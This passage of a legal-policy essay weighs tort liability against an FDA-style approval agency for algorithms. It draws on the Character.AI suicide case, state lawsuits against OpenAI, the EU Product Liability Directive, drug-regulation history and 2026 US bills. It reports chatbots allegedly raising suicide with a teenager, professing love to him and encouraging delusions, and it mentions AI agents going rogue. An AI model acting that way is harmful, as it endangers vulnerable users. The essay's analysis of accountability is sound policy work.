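New York City has tried a modest form of advance control. Since 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide that their tools are not covered. The audits cover race and sex but not age, so they would not have tested the age discrimination claim, which has got furthest against Workday.

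### Garcia v. Character Technologies

With chatbots, outsiders can often see exactly what the program did. The difficulty is showing what it did to the person using it.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after his last exchange with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger.

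The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at such an early stage. She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. Failing to check users' ages is a matter of design. A chatbot's tendency to declare love for its user is harder to classify, because the company chose to make the characters seem human but nobody wrote the particular sentences.

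Google said it had not designed or managed the app. Garcia replied that the founders had developed the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google had later helped build its technology into the product. Conway let her pursue Google both as the maker of a component and for allegedly assisting the other company's wrongdoing. These old legal categories fit Tutt's picture of an algorithm handled by several parties in turn better than he might have expected. They make it possible to sue more than one company, but a jury would still have had to decide each company's share of the blame.

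A jury would also have had to decide what caused Sewell's death. Garcia said her son had withdrawn from his family and school as he used the app more, and that the chatbot had brought up suicide with him more than once. But a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and in some exchanges the chatbot had told him not to hurt himself. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. Even an engineer who could explain every calculation in the model could not tell a jury whether Sewell would have lived if he had not used the chatbot.

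OpenAI has made this kind of argument in a similar case, a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. The company said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used its chatbot, ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide the question for Sewell. Character Technologies had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, about a year after Garcia sued. It cited press reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuit was not the only reason. The company changed a risky product without waiting for a verdict, but too late for the children whose families were already suing.

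### When a state sues instead

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

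This is public enforcement, which differs from a tort claim in what the plaintiff must prove and who benefits. Garcia had to connect a company's conduct to one death. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers can usually win by showing that the company's safety claims were deceptive, without proving what caused any particular injury. It can seek penalties and a court order changing how the company behaves, and it can act on harms too small for any one victim to sue over. But penalties do not normally compensate the injured, so families still have to bring their own cases, and OpenAI faces more than a dozen of them.

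Although the states have avoided some of the difficulty of tracing harm, they are still acting after the harm they allege, nearly four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How specific must foresight be?

Even a victim who can prove causation may lose if the harm was not foreseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor whose work Tutt draws on, raised this problem in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). Machines that behave in useful ways nobody planned will sometimes cause unplanned harm too, and a court may find a victim but no person who could have foreseen the harm.

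The usual reply, that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, does not always help the victim. It did in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963. Workmen had left a manhole open and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked one in, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, so the judges held the workmen's employer liable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory cover fell into a vat of molten liquid and set off an unknown chemical reaction, which threw the liquid over a worker. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost.

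The two cases are hard to reconcile, and the result seems to depend on how broadly a judge describes the harm. Nobody at Character Technologies could have predicted the chatbot's last message to Sewell, but it was much easier to predict that a chatbot might worsen a vulnerable user's despair, particularly after newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man in 2023 following long conversations with one. Conway accepted at the preliminary stage that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

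Calo's problem is therefore most serious the first time a new kind of failure appears, because once newspapers have reported it, the next developer can hardly claim surprise. That publicity helps with later cases, but Tutt wants an agency partly to prevent the first one.

### Europe's new liability rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also discusses harms that are hard to trace and the gap between what developers know about their systems and what outsiders can check. The European Union has responded to both problems by changing the rules of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove a defect, damage and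 a causal link between them.

Under the European rule, if the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. In Benavides, the judge made Tesla pay costs for failing to find its crash data. Under the European rule, failing to hand over such evidence could have led the court to presume that the car was defective.

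The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is the kind such a defect typically causes. The directive goes further for cases like the ones Tutt describes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company must rebut the presumption. In the earlier example of the $40,000 precaution, such rules would change the company's decision if they raised the victim's chance of proving the case from 30% to above 40%.

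Dividing responsibility also becomes easier, at least for the victim. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and so can a company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market. If several parties are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they must settle their shares among themselves. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supplied it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product remains responsible for that product. Whether Tutt's seller of training data would be liable is less clear, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

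The directive does not settle the argument over foreseeability. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance is not enough, so a developer that tested too little could not rely on that as a defence. The defence might still succeed if the system failed in a way that no existing test could detect.

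The directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own, so the new presumptions would not help a European claimant in Mobley's position or an investor who lost money because of Tutt's trading program.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these claims by making evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission used discrimination in recruitment as an example. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

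Rejected applicants in Europe can still use discrimination law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has established facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, or on what basis, though a national court could take into account the company's refusal to tell her anything. She at least had reason to be suspicious, because the company had advertised the same job again after rejecting her.

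## Drugs: approval before sale compared with liability after harm

Europe's new liability rules apply only after somebody has been hurt. Drug law applies earlier, and Tutt answers people who doubt that algorithms need a regulatory agency mainly with the history of the FDA.

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, that children would swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting ingredient of antifreeze, without testing the mixture on animals or people. No law required such tests. The mixture poisoned and killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, before the FDA could track down the remaining bottles. The following year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

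In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular abroad. The FDA held up the application for over a year because the evidence was poor, and in that time doctors in other countries found that the drug caused birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide had severe disabilities, but only a handful were American. Tutt explains that even those cases arose because companies could distribute unapproved drugs through doctors if they called it an experiment. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials and began to require proof that a drug works.

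Tutt thinks Americans tend to resist regulation until a disaster happens and then demand it. He wants Congress to create an agency for algorithms before such a disaster.

### What the drug analogy assumes

The drug analogy helps Tutt most with the problem of opacity. Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work. The FDA can still approve these drugs because trials compare outcomes for patients who take them with outcomes for patients who don't. An agency could likewise approve an algorithm that nobody can explain, as long as its results can be measured.

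The sulfanilamide deaths also show that liability can fail to prevent harm even when the cause is easy to trace. Doctors identified the cause within weeks. Massengill had risked lawsuits from families and damage to its reputation, but it still did not run a cheap animal test. Its owner denied responsibility and said that nobody could have foreseen the results.

Thalidomide is closer to the slow, hidden harm that worries Tutt, but it is weaker evidence for advance testing than it looks. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than people, so the usual animal tests of the time would probably have missed the birth defects. The delay protected Americans only because women in other countries had already taken the drug, which is how the FDA learned of the defects.

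Tutt's proposal assumes that companies can test safety before sale, which is easier with drugs than with most algorithms. A pill is chemically the same in every bottle, and the company has to name the condition the drug treats. But trials can still miss rare reactions. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, regulators can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Self-driving cars need such long mileage tests for the same reason. An algorithm may also change with every update, and people use a chatbot for anything from homework to medical advice, so regulators can learn little about other versions and uses from a trial of one version in one use.

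### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because a company tends to know its own product better than an official does, and under liability the company decides how much care to take. Tutt treats developers' superior knowledge as a reason to have an expert agency. That knowledge is a good reason not to rely on buyers, but Shavell compares what the company knows with what the regulator knows, and Tutt does not show that his agency would know more than the developer.

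Developers have less of an advantage if, as Tutt also thinks, they often can't predict how their own systems will behave. Shavell's model allows for a danger that many companies share and only the regulator knows about. That happened in 1937, when the FDA knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous and Massengill evidently did not. An agency that had seen every developer's test results and accidents might be in the same position with algorithms.

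Ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company has $1 billion, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $1 billion one. This favours advance regulation of the programs that run power grids, which Tutt includes among his examples of dangerous algorithms. The limit on what a company can pay matters much less for a single car crash when the defendant is as rich as Tesla. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but insurers would have to price a risk they have little experience with.

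The strongest support for Tutt in Shavell's analysis is the possibility that companies will escape suit. They can escape when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, as is often true of pollution and other health hazards. This is also true of hiring software, but much less so of a driverless car that hits a cyclist.

Liability is generally cheaper to run, because courts spend nothing on products that never hurt anyone, whereas an agency has to examine every product. A case like Benavides can be very expensive, though. Tutt would limit the agency's costs by exempting all but the most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms, but officials would first have to decide which those are.

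### When using both is better

Shavell's finding that liability and regulation generally work best together depends on how well liability works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that spends $100,000 on safety has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and doubling the spending halves the chance. An accident with a warehouse robot would do $10 million of harm, and one with a program controlling a chemical plant would do $90 million. The total cost of precautions and expected accidents is lowest if the robot's maker spends $100,000 and the plant program's maker spends $300,000.

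A regulator who can't tell how much harm each product might do has to set one standard for both. The best single standard is about $224,000, which is too high for the robot and too low for the plant program.

If victims can also sue and have a 64% chance of recovering their losses, the plant program's maker will choose to spend $240,000 whatever the standard is. The regulator can therefore lower the standard to $100,000, which suits the robot, and the total cost for the two products falls from about $894,000 to $815,000. But if victims have only a 25% chance, the plant program's maker would choose to spend just $150,000. The regulator then has to keep the standard at $224,000, and liability does not reduce the total cost.

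Shavell proves this more generally. Combining regulation and liability is best if liability works moderately well, but if it works very badly, regulation alone does just as well. So the more pessimistic Tutt is about courts, the less reason he has to keep lawsuits as a deterrent alongside the agency he proposes. However, the model covers only deterrence, and victims would still need compensation.

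### Certification and information from lawsuits

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. Companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, and the victim could collect the full amount from any of them.

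This makes the agency's mistakes less harmful than they would be under Tutt's scheme, because a developer who thinks the agency has wrongly refused a safe product can release it anyway and pay damages if it turns out to be dangerous. But strict liability does little to deter companies that can't pay or that victims can't identify, and for those companies regulation is the better choice by Shavell's tests. Anyone hurt by a certified system would also have to prove carelessness, an issue Tutt thinks courts will handle badly.

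Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, starts from medical products in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Lawsuits over these products continue alongside federal regulation and can reveal dangers the regulator did not know about. Because AI products keep changing after release, she thinks the FDA should put less emphasis on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. She wants liability to keep supplying information and deterrence, especially while the new system is being developed.

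Benavides partly supports her argument, since the plaintiffs' experts recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. But settlements weaken it. Garcia's case, for example, settled before a trial could make the company's evidence public.

### Does approval protect a company from lawsuits?

Tutt expects innovators to want preemption "from local and ex post liability". If Congress granted it, approval would end much of a company's exposure to lawsuits, whereas Scherer's proposal would only reduce it. Regulators would also lose the information that Sharkey values.

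American drug companies do not generally get this protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the court reasoned that the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. A company can avoid liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

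Makers of generic drugs must copy the original manufacturer's label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law therefore blocks claims against them for inadequate warnings. Patients with the same injury from the same drug may have very different rights depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or the generic version.

Medical device makers have more protection from lawsuits because Congress wrote an express preemption rule for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rule bars most state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process, although patients can still sue a company for breaking FDA requirements. Makers get much less protection for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product.

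Congress could therefore create Tutt's FDA for algorithms without preempting tort suits. If the statute didn't mention lawsuits, preemption might depend largely on how the agency treated software updates. A developer that could fix its software without permission would resemble the company that Levine sued, but one that needed permission for every change could argue, like a generic drug maker, that federal law had prevented it from making the product safer.

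### Objections to licensing

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued against advance approval in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He argues that competition, lawsuits, recalls and consumer-protection law can deal with most problems as they appear, while approval favours large companies that can afford the process and discourages useful products that nobody ever sees.

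Drugs provide some evidence that requiring approval before sale can keep useful products off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, without any clear improvement in how well new drugs worked. Other researchers replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. But regulators do have the incentive to delay that worried Peltzman, because the public blames an agency far more readily for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one. If a self-driving car is safer than human drivers, more people will die in crashes each year its approval is delayed.

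Thierer's position depends on remedies after harm working reasonably well, which Tutt disputes. It is persuasive where victims know what hurt them and the company can pay, but much less so where the harm stays hidden or would bankrupt the company.

The economist John Cochrane objected to Posner and Weyl's proposal for financial products because it lacked an objective test like those for drugs. The same lack would be a serious problem for some algorithms. An agency can count a self-driving car's accidents or compare how often a hiring program selects men and women, even if collecting enough data takes years. But nobody has an equally good measure of whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager, so an agency would have to rely on its officials' judgement.

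Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist whose history of the FDA Tutt cites, examined approval rules with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). These rules require a company to complete certain experiments before the government will license its product. They suit products that officials can define clearly and whose likely harms they know how to test for. Carpenter and Ezell found that the most advanced AI models fit poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and many parties help build and use each system. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could improve the fit.

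Carpenter has also argued that approval can help a market grow, because people buy more readily when they trust the products. This is a fair answer to Thierer only if the agency's tests deserve that trust. Under Carpenter and Ezell's conditions, a driving system limited to particular roads is a much better candidate for approval than a general-purpose chatbot.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

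Tutt compared his proposed agency with regulation by the states and by existing federal agencies. In a footnote, he wrote that, given Congress's long practice, he thought it was safe to assume Congress would not regulate algorithms through detailed legislation or "a kind of federal tort regulatory system".

By October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. However, experts doubted that American law covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they go rogue. Several members of Congress wanted to make such lawsuits easier:

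- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported.
- Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, had the details). These are the strangers whom Polinsky and Shavell think market pressure protects least.

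The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, comes closest to the federal tort system that Tutt ruled out. It would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the company that had used the system.

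The bill also addresses the tracing problem Tutt raises. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would let a court infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would help the cyclist hit by a driverless car that swerved for no apparent reason, but it would help much less in the case of a chatbot user's suicide, which can have many other causes.

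Other proposals put more weight on control before harm. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

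A power to block is weaker than Tutt's pre-market approval if a company may release its model unless the government objects. Officials would then have to find the danger in time, whereas Tutt's scheme would require the company to prove safety first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. It was also unclear whether an injured person could sue a company for breaching the duty of care.

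The proposals treat state law differently. A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft from March, would impose a duty of care and liability and preempt some state rules, but it would let states give people greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would also let states go further, so developers could still face the fifty different standards that Tutt wanted to avoid.

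None of these proposals had become law by November 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections and began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability for when they take control in January 2027. Bills left over from the current Congress will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

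Tutt's prediction about Congress has therefore held for nine years, but it is no longer a safe reason to leave a federal tort system out of the comparison. Such a system could ease the burden of proof and set a national minimum standard without requiring approval before sale. Victims of hidden harms would still have nobody to sue, and the system could not make a company pay more in damages than its assets are worth.
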